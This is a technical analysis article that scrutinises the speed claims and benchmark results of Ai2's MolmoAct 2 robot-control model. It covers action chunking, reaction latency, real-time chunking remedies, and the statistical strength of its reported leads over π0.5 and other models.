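On LIBERO, MolmoAct 2 takes about 180 milliseconds to compute one second of movement. The robot then carries out that second of movement without looking at the scene again. Ai2's claim that the model runs "up to 37x faster" than its predecessor refers only to the computation time.

### Is it 37 times faster?

In Ai2's comparison, a call took 6,700 milliseconds with the first MolmoAct and 180 with the new base model, both on one H100. But the first MolmoAct also predicted depth and a path before it moved, which the new base model doesn't do. MolmoAct 2-Think does predict depth and takes 790 milliseconds, making it about 8.5 times faster than the first MolmoAct. These two models still differ, because MolmoAct 2-Think skips the path and has a smaller language model.

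The claim understates the new model's speedup in one respect. On LIBERO, each call to MolmoAct 2 produces ten commands, up from eight with the first MolmoAct. Per command, the base MolmoAct 2 is about 47 times faster than the first MolmoAct, and MolmoAct 2-Think is about 11 times faster.

Part of the gain comes from tuning the software. Before tuning, a call to the base model took 434 milliseconds, one-fifteenth as long as a call to the first MolmoAct. Ai2 doesn't say whether it tuned the older model's software before timing that model.

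The old model was also unusually slow. *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 253 milliseconds per call for π0.5 on an H200, a newer Nvidia processor. The software differed, so this doesn't show which model is faster on equal terms, but it suggests that 180 milliseconds is fairly ordinary for a current VLA.

### Where the speed comes from

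Fang and colleagues report speed as a control rate, which is the number of commands in a chunk divided by the time one call takes. The table gives milliseconds per call, calculated from their rates and LIBERO's chunks of ten commands.

| Version | Base model | MolmoAct 2-Think |
|---|---|---|
| Action expert, original software | 434 ms (23.02 Hz) | 1,244 ms (8.04 Hz) |
| With stored results | 365 ms (27.39 Hz) | 1,029 ms (9.72 Hz) |
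| With stored results and CUDA Graphs | 179 ms (55.79 Hz) | 787 ms (12.71 Hz) |
| Motion as tokens, with both optimisations | 706 ms (14.17 Hz) | 1,466 ms (6.82 Hz) |

The action expert increases speed the most. With the same optimisations, the base model takes almost four times as long to generate motion in the form of tokens as it takes to generate motion with the action expert, because the large language model has to run again for each token.

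The software saves another 69 milliseconds by storing the expert's converted copies of the VLM's keys and values instead of preparing them again for each of the expert's ten passes.

CUDA Graphs, a feature of Nvidia's software, save another 186 milliseconds. Normally, the computer's main processor sends the graphics processor one small operation at a time. The expert has 36 layers with three main steps each, so ten passes involve 1,080 steps, each made up of several operations. These finish so quickly that the H100 is idle much of the time between them. A CUDA Graph records the whole sequence once and then replays it without these delays. *MolmoAct2 on our panel* (2026), an outside developer's reading of the released code, also puts this gain at about twofold but gives no timings of its own.

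In MolmoAct 2-Think, the sequence changes with the number of depth cells that need updating, so Ai2 could record only parts of it. Fang and colleagues describe the resulting gain as smaller. It is smaller in proportion, but the two optimisations together save more time in MolmoAct 2-Think (457 ms) than in the base model (255 ms).

### What does 55.79 Hz measure?

The 55.79 Hz rate is ten commands divided by 0.179 seconds, not the number of times the robot checks its surroundings each second. The simulated robot in LIBERO uses only ten commands a second, and the model receives new pictures once every ten commands.

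Longer chunks would raise the command rate without making the robot react any faster. If a call for a pair of YAM arms also took 179 milliseconds, its 30 commands would give a rate of 168 Hz, but the robot would still check its surroundings only about once a second. Fang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that 55.79 Hz measures throughput, not how fast the robot reacts. Ai2 is less careful in its announcement, where it describes a robot that "responds to its environment in near-real time" but admits further down that the robot can't adjust partway through a batch of moves.

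A faster call shortens the pause between chunks. At the LIBERO timings, a real robot that waited for each call to finish would be moving 85% of the time with the base model, 56% with MolmoAct 2-Think and 11% with the first MolmoAct. A slower processor or a network connection would lengthen the pauses. Fang and colleagues give timings only for LIBERO on an H100, so anyone running the model on a cheaper graphics card will have to measure their own.

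### A bump in the middle of a chunk

Suppose a pair of YAM arms is reaching for a mug, and each call takes 180 milliseconds:

- **0 ms:** The cameras take pictures and the model starts to work.
- **180 ms:** The arms start on the first of 30 commands.
- **213 ms:** Somebody knocks the mug aside. The arms still have 29 commands left.
- **1,180 ms:** The arms finish the last command and the cameras take new pictures.
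- **1,360 ms:** The arms start on the first command that takes the mug's new position into account.

For 0.97 seconds after the knock, the gripper keeps moving toward where the mug was, covering about 19 centimetres at 20 centimetres a second. It then waits for the next call, so the correction starts 1.15 seconds after the knock. With MolmoAct 2-Think, the correction would start after about 1.76 seconds.

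If somebody bumps the arm instead, the effect depends on how the robot interprets its commands. A YAM arm receives target joint angles, so its motors will tend to pull it back to the planned path. This helps if nothing else has moved. But if the arm has run into a box, it may keep pushing against the box until the chunk of commands ends.

LIBERO barely tests for this weakness, because its objects mostly stay still until the robot touches them. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) considered the standard simulated benchmarks too static for testing reactions, so they built 12 fast-moving tasks for *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*.

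### Why movements can jerk

The action expert generates each chunk from fresh random noise, and its training doesn't penalise a mismatch between the end of one chunk and the start of the next. A joint might finish one chunk at 30° a second and start the next at 15°. The arm may also have to change direction suddenly, for example if the old chunk steers left around a bottle and the new one steers right.

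Black and colleagues point out that pausing between chunks also changes how the robot moves, which puts the network in situations that its demonstrations didn't include. The YAM and DROID training data contain few pauses, so stopping after every second of movement probably creates the same problem for MolmoAct 2.

### Running only part of each chunk

The simplest way to react sooner is to discard the end of each chunk. A YAM arm that executes only the first 10 of the 30 commands in a chunk gets new camera images after a third of a second. But it then needs three times as many chunks for the same movement, and if it waits 180 milliseconds between chunks, it moves only 65% of the time.

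Looking more often can also make the robot worse at its task. Chen and colleagues, who timed π0.5, trained it to predict 20 commands at a time for a real arm that takes 30 a second. They then varied how many of the 20 the arm executed before the next call to the model.

| Commands executed per call | Time between calls | Average success rate | Calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 s | 27.5% | 91.5 |
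| 10 | 0.33 s | 67.9% | 32.7 |
| 15 | 0.50 s | 79.2% | 17.7 |
| 20 | 0.67 s | 73.3% | 12.4 |
| Adaptive, 13.5 on average | 0.45 s | 84.6% | 17.2 |

The times exclude any wait for the model. The averages cover four tasks with 20 or 30 trials each, which is enough to show that five commands per chunk are far too few. One likely reason is that starting new chunks often gives the arm more chances to switch between plans, which Black and colleagues describe as a general risk of running only a short part of each chunk.

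In the adaptive version, the model generates eight candidate chunks at once and selects a representative one. It then regenerates parts of that chunk and executes only the commands up to the first one that changes too much. The arm therefore executes more commands per call in free space than near contact. These steps add about 36 milliseconds per call.

The adaptive version's 5.4-point lead across 15 commands is about 1.1 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Nearly all of the lead comes from hanging a mug on a hook, which the arm did in 12 of 20 trials with the adaptive version, compared with 7 with the non-adaptive one. The adaptive version did slightly worse at stacking cubes.

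The best number for MolmoAct 2 could be quite different, since its chunks are longer and its training data are different. Fang and colleagues report no test in which the robot executed only part of a chunk.

### Planning the next chunk while moving

Another remedy is asynchronous execution, in which the model starts on the next chunk before the current one runs out. At 30 commands a second, a 180-millisecond call lasts about five and a half commands, so the software would have to start it with six commands left to keep the arm from stopping. But the new chunk would be based on pictures that were already six commands old, and the motion could still change abruptly between chunks.

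Averaging the old and new action chunks where they overlap makes the transition smoother, but the average of two good plans can be a bad one. If one plan goes left around the bottle and the other goes right, their average can run into it.

Black and colleagues developed real-time chunking (RTC) to solve both problems. It makes the start of the new chunk continue the old one and lets the rest adapt to the new pictures. Suppose MolmoAct 2 starts a new call after executing 15 of its 30 commands:

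1. **Freeze.** The arm will execute about five more commands while it waits, so RTC ties the first five commands of the new chunk to those.
2. **Blend.** The next ten commands overlap with the rest of the old chunk. RTC pulls them towards the old plan with a weight that falls from 0.78 to almost zero.
3. **Generate.** The last 15 commands extend beyond the old chunk, so RTC leaves the model free to choose them.

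At each step in turning noise into motion, the software estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old plan and adjusts the velocity to bring the two closer. The method works on any model that uses flow matching, without retraining.

Black and two colleagues at Physical Intelligence tested RTC with π0.5 on six tasks using a real two-armed robot. The robot performed the same motion 20% faster than when it stopped to wait, and it could light a match despite delays of more than 300 milliseconds. The company reports that RTC sped up every task it tested.

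RTC has a limit that matters for MolmoAct 2-Think. If the delay lasts d commands and the chunk has H, the number s that the robot executes between the starts of two calls must satisfy

d ≤ s ≤ H − d.

For the base model, d is 5 and H is 30, so s can be anything from 5 to 25. A call to MolmoAct 2-Think takes 790 milliseconds, or 23 whole commands, so d is 23. Then s would have to be at least 23 and at most 7, which is impossible. RTC can only work with chunks of this length if a call takes less than about 530 milliseconds.

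The adjustments also take time. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) notes that this added delay can hurt performance, and proposes preparing the model for delays during training instead, which adds nothing to the time per call. Chef Robotics' *Latency-Aware Vision-Language-Action Models (VLAs) with System Identification for Real-Time Robot Control* (2026) takes a similar approach. The company measured the delays in a two-armed robot that takes 30 commands a second and shifted the training targets to compensate. In its own test, sudden changes in speed fell by 64.9%, though smoother movement doesn't necessarily mean the robot completes more tasks.

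### Does MolmoAct 2 use any of these remedies?

Ai2's release of MolmoAct 2 uses none of these methods. LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics software, offers the simplest one. According to Hugging Face, the n_action_steps setting controls how many commands the robot executes before the next call to the model. For LIBERO, the instructions recommend executing the whole chunk.

LeRobot also includes real-time chunking (RTC), but apparently not yet for MolmoAct 2. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* announced support for the model and a new tool for running models on real robots, which has an RTC mode. In August 2026, however, Hugging Face's guide to that mode, *Real-Time Chunking (RTC)*, named π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA as examples but did not mention MolmoAct 2, and the instructions for MolmoAct 2 did not mention RTC. Strands Labs' *lerobot local*, which describes an add-on for LeRobot, lists settings for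 both but does not state that they work together.

The base model is in principle a good candidate for real-time chunking (RTC), because it uses flow matching and its delay is short enough. If it started each call as soon as the last one finished, the longest wait between a change in the scene and the first adapted command would fall from about 1.36 seconds to about 0.36. The actual wait would be somewhat longer, because RTC needs an extra calculation at each of the expert's ten steps. Ai2's recorded CUDA Graph doesn't include that calculation, so a developer would have to record a new graph or give up some of the speed that CUDA Graphs provide.

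## How well does it work without training on the task?

On a real Franka arm, MolmoAct 2 completed simple pick-and-place tasks about twice as often as π0.5. Ai2 had not trained either model on those tasks. MolmoAct 2's lead was less clear on the low-cost SO-100 arm. In simulation, it usually came out ahead but failed most attempts.

Ai2 calls this working "out of the box" in its announcement and "zero-shot" in the technical report. The model had already seen the type of robot it was tested on, because Ai2 used the versions it had made for each robot type, after another 100,000 training steps on recordings from that type alone. The scenes, the objects and the position of the outside camera were new. Fang and colleagues say that all the objects were unseen in training, which presumably refers to those particular objects, since DROID covers hundreds of real settings and very likely contains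 other apples and plates.

Fang and colleagues tested the Franka and SO-100/101 versions without training them on the task, but they report no such result for the YAM version. Ai2 promises two-armed skills out of the box, yet every success rate it reports for YAM arms comes from a model trained further on the task.

### Five tasks in a kitchen

For the Franka tests, Ai2 set up an arm in a kitchen with one camera on the wrist and one to the side. It chose five tasks, arranged the objects in three ways for each, and gave every model five attempts per arrangement. The camera positions were the same for all the models.

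MolmoAct 2 was compared with the version of π0.5 fine-tuned on DROID and with MolmoBot, an earlier Ai2 model also built on Molmo 2. According to *MolmoB0T* (2026), the paper that introduced it, MolmoBot was trained on simulated demonstrations, without any data from real robots.

| Task | MolmoAct 2 | MolmoBot | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple on a plate | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Pipette in a tray | 13 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
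| Red cube inside a roll of tape | 14 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Knife in a box | 14 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Several objects in a bowl (average score) | 62.0% | 28.6% | 46.2% |
| Average | 87.1% | 48.4% | 45.2% |

The bowl task is scored in thirds of a point, so MolmoAct 2's 62% is an average score rather than a success rate. If each third stands for one object, MolmoAct 2 moved 28 of 45 objects into the bowl, π0.5 moved 21, and MolmoBot moved 13. MolmoAct 2 was much less reliable on this task than on the single-object tasks.

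The other four tasks are pass or fail, so their results can be pooled. MolmoAct 2 succeeded in 56 of 60 trials (93%), MolmoBot in 32 (53%) and π0.5 in 27 (45%). If all the trials were independent, the 48-point gap between MolmoAct 2 and π0.5 would be 6.7 standard errors.

The trials aren't fully independent, because a model that misses a pipette in one spot will probably miss it there again. On these four tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 13 of 20 trials with the first arrangement, 12 of 20 with the second and only 2 of 20 with the third. A more cautious calculation treats each of the 12 combinations of task and arrangement as a single observation. MolmoAct 2 did better than π0.5 in ten, tied in one and did worse in one. The gap in success rates is still 48 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 24 to 72, which is well beyond what chance would explain.

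The interval applies only to tasks like these four. In each, the arm picks up one small object and puts it down somewhere else. All the trials took place in one kitchen, and none involved opening a drawer, pouring or handling cloth. Ai2 chose the tasks and ran the trials itself.

### Five tasks on a low-cost arm

The SO-100 tests followed a similar plan, with a wrist camera, an outside camera and 15 trials per task. Ai2 compared MolmoAct 2 with SmolVLA, a small open model for cheap robots, and with a version of π0 that Ai2 had fine-tuned on its SO-100/101 data. Using the same robot data for MolmoAct 2 and π0 makes their comparison fairer, but π0 is an older model, and its score depends on how well Ai2 trained it.

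| Task | MolmoAct 2 | π0, fine-tuned by Ai2 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork on a plate | 70.0 | 30.0 | 3.3 |
| Stack blocks | 20.0 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Tissues in a basket | 73.3 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Pen on a notebook | 86.7 | 80.0 | 3.3 |
| Block in a box | 33.3 | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 56.7 | 45.3 | 2.3 |

These are average scores, although one of the report's tables labels them as success rates. An attempt scores 0.25 if the robot reaches the object, 0.5 if it picks the object up and 1 if it finishes the task. MolmoAct 2's 20% for stacking blocks equals three points over 15 attempts. It could have stacked the blocks three times, or reached a block 12 times and never picked one up.

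Fang and colleagues don't report how many attempts fully succeeded, but the possible range can be worked out from the scores. MolmoAct 2 fully succeeded in between 24 and 42 of its 75 attempts (32% to 56%), and the fine-tuned π0 in between 21 and 33 (28% to 44%). Because the ranges overlap, it isn't certain that MolmoAct 2 succeeded more often.

The largest difference in the table is on putting a block in a box, where MolmoAct 2 scored 33.3% and π0 scored 90.0%, a gap of at least 3.9 standard errors. Fang and colleagues don't discuss this gap in their results. The difficulty of the task doesn't easily explain it, since MolmoAct 2 did well with a fork and a pen, which look harder to grasp than a block.

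The average therefore depends heavily on which tasks Ai2 picked. One more task with a loss of that size would have eliminated the 11-point lead. MolmoAct 2 is clearly better than SmolVLA on this arm, but five tasks are too few to rank it against π0.

### MolmoSpaces

Ai2 also used two simulated benchmarks of its own, both modelled on the DROID setup. Duan worked on the first and Fang on the second.

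Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces*, present a collection of more than 230,000 indoor scenes and 130,000 objects, along with a set of standard tasks. Ai2 tested MolmoAct 2 on four of them:

- **Pick:** lift an object by at least 1 cm.
- **Pick and place:** move an object into or onto another one, which has to carry at least half of its weight. The arm must not push the receiving object more than 10 cm or turn it more than 45°.
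- **Open:** open a closed drawer, cabinet, microwave or fridge by at least 15%.
- **Close:** start with one of these half open and leave it at most 15% open.

| Task | MolmoAct 2 | π0.5 | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 43.7 ± 3.1 | 36.4 ± 2.9 | 16.2 ± 2.6 |
| Pick and place | 26.7 ± 2.8 | 13.6 ± 2.2 | 12.5 ± 2.0 |
| Open | 9.5 ± 2.0 | 22.7 ± 2.6 | 11.0 ± 2.0 |
| Close | 70.8 ± 3.0 | 65.1 ± 3.1 | 53.1 ± 3.2 |
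| Average | 37.7 | 34.5 | 23.2 |

MolmoAct 2 has the highest average, but it opened drawers and doors less than half as often as π0.5. It also scored slightly below π0 and below LAP-VLA, another open model, which reached 11.4%. Success required opening a drawer or door only 15% of the way, and the arm failed to do that in about nine attempts out of ten. The kitchen tests didn't include this kind of task, so the 87% result there is no reason to expect better performance on a real cabinet.

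Fang and colleagues say that they ran enough trials for the 3.2-point lead in the average to be statistically significant. Their own table doesn't support this if its labels are right. It describes the numbers after the ± signs as standard errors. The standard error of MolmoAct 2's average is then

¼ × √(3.1² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 3.0²) ≈ 1.4 points.

The standard error for π0.5 is also about 1.4, so the standard error of the difference is 1.9. The lead is about 1.7 standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 10% of the time.

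But the margins may be mislabeled. With 1,000 trials, a success rate of 43.7% has a standard error of 1.6 points and a 95% margin of 3.1 points, which matches the table. The other seven margins for MolmoAct 2 and π0.5 are also within 0.2 points of the 95% margins for 1,000 trials. Fang and colleagues report margins of about the same size for their other simulated benchmark and label them 95% intervals. If the MolmoSpaces margins are also 95% margins, the lead is about 3.3 standard errors and the claim of significance holds.

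MolmoAct 2's overall lead over π0.5 comes from giving four very different tasks equal weight. It scores 13 points higher than π0.5 at picking and placing but 13 points lower at opening. π0.5 may be the better choice for a robot that mostly has to fetch things from cupboards.

### The MolmoBot benchmark

Ai2 uses the name MolmoBot for a benchmark as well as for the model in the kitchen tests. The benchmark has seven tests, each with 1,000 attempts in simulated houses. The arm gets 20 seconds to pick something up or 40 seconds to pick it up and place it.

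For the placing tests, Ai2 reports two success rates, separated by a slash in the table. The higher one counts an attempt as a success if the object was in the right place at any moment, and the lower one only if it was there at the end. Fang and colleagues leave the MolmoBot model out of their version of this table, so its scores here come from *MolmoB0T*.

| Test | MolmoAct 2 | π0.5 | MolmoBot model |
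|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, few kinds of object | 35.6 | 18.1 | 93.5 |
| Pick, varied objects | 18.9 | 6.4 | 66.8 |
| The same, with different rendering software | 20.5 | 7.0 | 64.0 |
| The same, with the outside camera placed at random | 15.4 | 8.0 | 63.7 |
| Place in or on another object | 15.8 / 7.8 | 11.7 / 7.6 | 66.4 / 57.7 |
| Place next to another object | 20.9 / 14.4 | 8.2 / 6.2 | 26.4 / 20.2 |
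| Place on the object of a given colour | 17.2 / 8.8 | 10.4 / 6.7 | 67.8 / 60.0 |
| Average, success at any moment | 20.6 | 10.0 | 64.1 |
| Average, final state for placing | 17.3 | 8.6 | 60.8 |

By either average, MolmoAct 2 does about twice as well as π0.5. (The announcement gives π0.5 a slightly higher average, 10.3%.) Most of the advantage comes from picking things up and from placing them next to something. On ordinary pick-and-place, the two models score about the same at the end of the attempt, 7.8% and 7.6%.

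MolmoAct 2 had the object in the right place at some point in 15.8% of those attempts, but in half of those cases it was no longer there at the end. Some objects had probably been put down badly and fell or slid away. Fang and colleagues also describe models that keep picking up an object they have already placed correctly. Kim and colleagues observed the same behavior in the π models, which sometimes completed a task and then undid it. For uses where the object must stay in place, the success rate at the end of the attempt is the more relevant measure.

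The training data may be part of the cause. MolmoAct 2 has no separate signal for "finished", and Ai2 cut the pauses out of the DROID recordings, so the model trained on few examples of an arm staying still after completing a task. The MolmoBot model kept 87% of its successes on the same test. Its simulated demonstrations end with the arm moving back to its starting position, and its developers trained it on the end of each task twice as often as on ordinary moments. MolmoBot also takes in new camera images about twice as often, because it executes only 8 of the 16 commands in each chunk. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

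Fang and colleagues call MolmoAct 2 the best VLA on both simulated benchmarks, but MolmoBot, which is also a VLA, scored three times as high on this one. MolmoBot could fairly be treated separately, since it was trained in the same kind of simulated house, while MolmoAct 2's robot recordings all came from real arms. However, Ai2 included MolmoBot in the kitchen comparison, where it scored lower than MolmoAct 2.

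### Why 87% in a kitchen and 21% in a simulator?

Both MolmoAct 2 and π0.5 scored more than four times as high in the kitchen as on the MolmoBot benchmark. The models come from different laboratories, so the similar drop in their scores is probably due mainly to differences between the tests.

Neither model had trained on simulated robot images, and simulated surfaces, shadows and contacts differ from real ones. When the MolmoBot team fine-tuned π0.5 on its simulated demonstrations, the model's average on the benchmark rose from 10.0% to 36.0%. MolmoAct 2 averaged 20.6% without this training, so fine-tuning on simulated data had a larger effect than the choice between the two models.

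The benchmark also covers far more situations than Ai2's kitchen test, which used five tasks in three arrangements each, or 15 situations in all. The simulator supplies thousands, some with objects that are awkward to grasp. MolmoAct 2's success rate at picking things up falls from 35.6% with a few kinds of object to about 20% with varied ones. Placing the outside camera at random lowers it further, to 15.4%, which matters to anyone who can't copy Ai2's camera position.

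Success rates can change a lot between real kitchens too. In the real-robot tests in *MolmoB0T*, the MolmoBot model succeeded in 79.2% of 120 trials across four rooms, and π0.5 in 39.2%. The later tests for MolmoAct 2 used a different room and different objects. On their four pass-or-fail tasks, MolmoBot's success rate was 53% and π0.5's was 45%, so MolmoBot's lead shrank from 40 points to 8.

The ranking of the models can reverse between simulation and real robots. MolmoBot beat MolmoAct 2 by 43 points in simulation and lost by 40 on those four kitchen tasks. A model that has trained in the simulator has an advantage there that it loses on a real arm. Kim and colleagues did find a correlation of 0.96 between picking scores in MolmoSpaces and results from 752 trials on real robots, meaning that models with better scores in the simulator also tended to do better on real arms. But the π models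 in that comparison had trained mainly on real recordings, so the simulator was equally unfamiliar to all of them. The link is less certain for opening and closing, which make up half of MolmoAct 2's MolmoSpaces average, because Kim and colleagues had fewer real trials of those tasks.

Small choices in how a test is set up can affect the results as much as the choice of model. Kim and colleagues found that π0.5 led π0 by 14 points at picking up objects with some wordings of the instruction. When they used verbs that are common in DROID, the two models scored within one point of each other. Changing the arm's starting position also lowered π0.5's success rate, and covering its wrist camera cut it to 2%. Changing the lighting brightness had little effect.

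## How well does it learn new tasks from demonstrations?

After training on demonstrations of the tasks, MolmoAct 2 succeeded in 97% of attempts on LIBERO and about 44% on RoboEval, a harder simulation. It scored 51% in trials with real two-armed robots. Its average was the highest in all three comparisons, but only its lead on real robots is clearly larger than chance would produce.

Fine-tuning is the normal way to use the model. On the download page, Fang and colleagues describe the general version as a foundation for further training, not a ready-to-run policy. They argue in the technical report that a VLA must adapt from "only a handful of demonstrations". LIBERO supplies 50 per task. The report doesn't say how many were used in the real-robot trials, so those results measure how well the model learned but not how much data it needed. In *MolmoAct2-BimanualYAM*, a user named ASethi04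 trained the YAM version to put oranges in a bowl, which it could not do beforehand, using 80 demonstrations, or about 42 minutes of recordings.

### LIBERO

Ai2 trained a single model on the combined demonstrations from all four LIBERO suites. The table compares it with its two closest rivals, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
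| MolmoAct 2 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 97.7 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 94.4 | 97.0 |
| π0.5 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |

MolmoAct 2 had a higher average success rate than GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, but GR00T N1.7 did better on Goal and Long, and π0.5 did better on Spatial and Goal. Fang and colleagues write that MolmoAct 2 outperforms all strong baselines, but if every model had 2,000 trials, it succeeded only about four more times than GR00T N1.7 and seven more times than π0.5. The standard error of either difference is about 0.5 percentage points, or 10 successes, which is larger than both leads. MolmoAct 2-Think scored about a percentage point higher than MolmoAct 2.

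The choice of checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training, could also explain the lead. Ai2 trained for 50,000 steps but reported the best-performing checkpoint, from step 40,000. For MolmoAct 2-Think, it used the one from step 30,000. The report doesn't mention a separate set of trials for choosing checkpoints, so Ai2 presumably used the LIBERO scores themselves.

Picking the checkpoint with the highest score tends to overstate the success rate, because each score depends partly on luck. Suppose Ai2 compared five checkpoints, one for every 10,000 steps, and each had a true success rate of 97%. Over 2,000 trials, the measured rates would typically differ from the true rate by 0.4 points, and the highest of the five would be about 0.4 points too high on average. That is more than MolmoAct 2's lead over either rival. The other developers may have chosen their checkpoints the same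 way, which would make their scores slightly too high as well.

Even without this problem, LIBERO has become too easy a test to rank the best models. If a new model halves a 60% failure rate, its success rate rises 30 points, and 50 trials per model are enough to make that gap about 3.2 standard errors. Halving a 3% failure rate adds only 1.5 points, so the same certainty requires 2,000 trials per model. Ai2 would need about 19,000 trials per model to confirm a lead as small as MolmoAct 2's over π0.5, even at two standard errors.

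LIBERO still separates recent models from older ones such as OpenVLA, which scored 76.5%.

### RoboEval

RoboEval leaves much more room for improvement. It has eight tasks for a pair of simulated Franka arms, such as lifting a pot by both handles or passing a cube from one arm to the other. MolmoAct 2's main training included data from single Franka arms and pairs of YAM arms, but not from pairs of Franka arms. Ai2 trained one model for 10,000 steps on the demonstrations for all eight tasks.

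Ai2 gives the result as 0.443 for MolmoAct 2 and 0.405 for π0.5. The detailed table has the same average for π0.5 but only 0.435 for MolmoAct 2:

| Task | MolmoAct 2 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over a cube | 36% | 40% |
| Lift a pot | 32% | 52% |
| Lift a tray | 46% | 32% |
| Pack a box | 62% | 54% |
| Pick up a book | 30% | 22% |
| Turn a valve | 72% | 72% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 18% | 12% |
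| Stack two blocks | 52% | 40% |
| Average | 43.5% | 40.5% |

MolmoAct 2 won five tasks, tied one and lost two. The table covers attempts in which the objects' positions and angles both vary. The benchmark has other variations, so the 0.443 may come from a different set of attempts. If it does, comparing it with π0.5's 0.405 would mix two sets.

Every rate is a multiple of 2%, which is consistent with 50 attempts per task. If so, the standard error of the difference between the averages is about 3.3 points, slightly more than the three-point lead in the table and slightly less than the 3.8-point lead in the headline. The largest gap on any task is π0.5's 20-point lead at lifting the pot, which is about two standard errors for a single task. With eight tasks, at least one gap that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

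The other three models almost always failed. Diffusion Policy, which turns noise into motion without a large VLM, averaged 3%. X-VLA, an open VLA, and GR00T N1.5, an older version of the Nvidia model, averaged less than 2%. Fang and colleagues describe the RoboEval training only for MolmoAct 2, so it is hard to tell whether these models are that poor at the tasks or needed different training settings. Yi Ru Wang, the lead author of RoboEval, also worked on MolmoAct 2's simulation tests. Duan helped develop both the benchmark and the model.

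RoboEval also divides each task into stages, such as grasping, lifting and placing, and measures how many the arms complete. MolmoAct 2 completed 59% of the stages on average, and π0.5 completed 55%. On the tray task, MolmoAct 2 completed 91% of the stages but finished the task in 46% of attempts, so most of its failures there came near the end.

### Does it move more smoothly and safely?

RoboEval records how the arms move as well as whether they complete the task, because a robot can succeed and still hit the table on the way. The next table shows the results averaged over the eight tasks, with each task weighted equally.

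| Measure | MolmoAct 2 | π0.5 | Tasks on which MolmoAct 2 was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 6.0 s | 5.5 s | 4 of 8 |
| Joint path length | 11.0 rad | 14.6 rad | 6 of 8 |
| Collisions with surroundings | 2.3 | 3.1 | 5 of 8 |
| Collisions between the robot's own parts | 0.8 | 1.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Times an object slipped | 0.29 | 0.29 | 4 of 8, with 2 ties |
| Jerk of the gripper | 17.3 m/s³ | 19.6 m/s³ | 6 of 8 |

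Joint path length is the total amount the joints turn. Jerk measures how abruptly the acceleration changes, so a lower value means smoother motion. The robot's joints turned about 25% less with MolmoAct 2 than with π0.5, and the robot collided with itself less than half as often.

MolmoAct 2 took longer than π0.5 on half of the tasks and on average, although Fang and colleagues claim consistent improvements in efficiency. MolmoAct 2 needed about 8.8 seconds for each of the two book tasks, compared with 6.0 for π0.5.

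Two examples in their text also disagree with their table. For stacking two blocks, they write that joint path length fell by about half, from 2.16 to 1.04, but in the table those numbers are collisions with the surroundings. Joint path length fell by 41%, from 10.44 to 6.16 radians. For turning the valve, they give π0.5's time as 9.69 seconds, but the table has 8.65. MolmoAct 2 took 8.51 seconds, so the two models were about equally fast.

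All of these averages are hard to interpret because they include failed attempts. A robot that keeps trying until the limit of 1,000 simulation steps has more time to bump into things, so a model that succeeds more often can have fewer collisions just because its attempts end sooner. π0.5 picked up the book in only 22% of attempts, yet its attempts lasted 459 steps on average. If every failure had run to the limit, the average would have been at least 780, so some failures must have ended early. Its shorter time on that task therefore doesn't show greater skill. Comparing only successful attempts would show more clearly which model moves better.

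Both models perform far worse than human operators, who in successful demonstrations turned the joints by only about 3.4 radians on average and almost never made the robot collide with itself.

### The Cortex AI trials

The strongest evidence that MolmoAct 2 learns new tasks well comes from trials with pairs of real YAM arms. Cortex AI, which helped collect the YAM dataset, set up and ran eight tasks in laboratories, kitchens and other rooms. Some trials used arms on a mobile base.

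A separate version of MolmoAct 2 was trained for each task and attempted it 50 times. Four other models were trained and tested the same way: π0.5, X-VLA, OpenVLA-OFT and Cosmos Policy. OpenVLA-OFT is the older OpenVLA with an improved fine-tuning method, and Cosmos Policy builds on a model trained to generate video.

| Task | MolmoAct 2 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Cosmos Policy | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
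| Store cups on a shelf | 100.0 | 96.0 | 85.9 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| Return test tubes to a tray | 67.0 | 42.0 | 17.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| Make popcorn | 64.0 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Stack cups | 54.0 | 60.5 | 62.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 |
| Store candy | 40.5 | 26.5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Prepare a pipette | 33.0 | 28.5 | 27.5 | 32.0 | 11.5 |
| Put toys away | 32.0 | 2.0 | 26.0 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Hang tools on a pegboard | 14.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
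| Average | 50.6 | 35.5 | 32.2 | 15.5 | 4.9 |

(The report's text gives MolmoAct 2's average as 50.1%.)

Fang and colleagues call these numbers success rates, but most of them can't be. With 50 pass-or-fail trials, every success rate would be a multiple of 2%, so a figure like 40.5% is impossible. The robots evidently earned partial credit, though the report doesn't explain how these tasks were scored. Ai2's announcement uses the more accurate word "score".

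The popcorn scores are consistent with scoring the task in five equal stages. If so, 64% could mean that MolmoAct 2 made popcorn in 32 of 50 attempts and completed no stages in the rest, or that it usually completed three or four stages but never finished. Its rate of complete success across all eight tasks can't be higher than its average score of 50.6%, and is probably lower.

MolmoAct 2 came first on seven of the eight tasks, but some of its leads were small. It beat Cosmos Policy by only one point at preparing a pipette, and OpenVLA-OFT by four points at storing cups. Its leads on the popcorn and test tube tasks are much too large to be due to chance alone.

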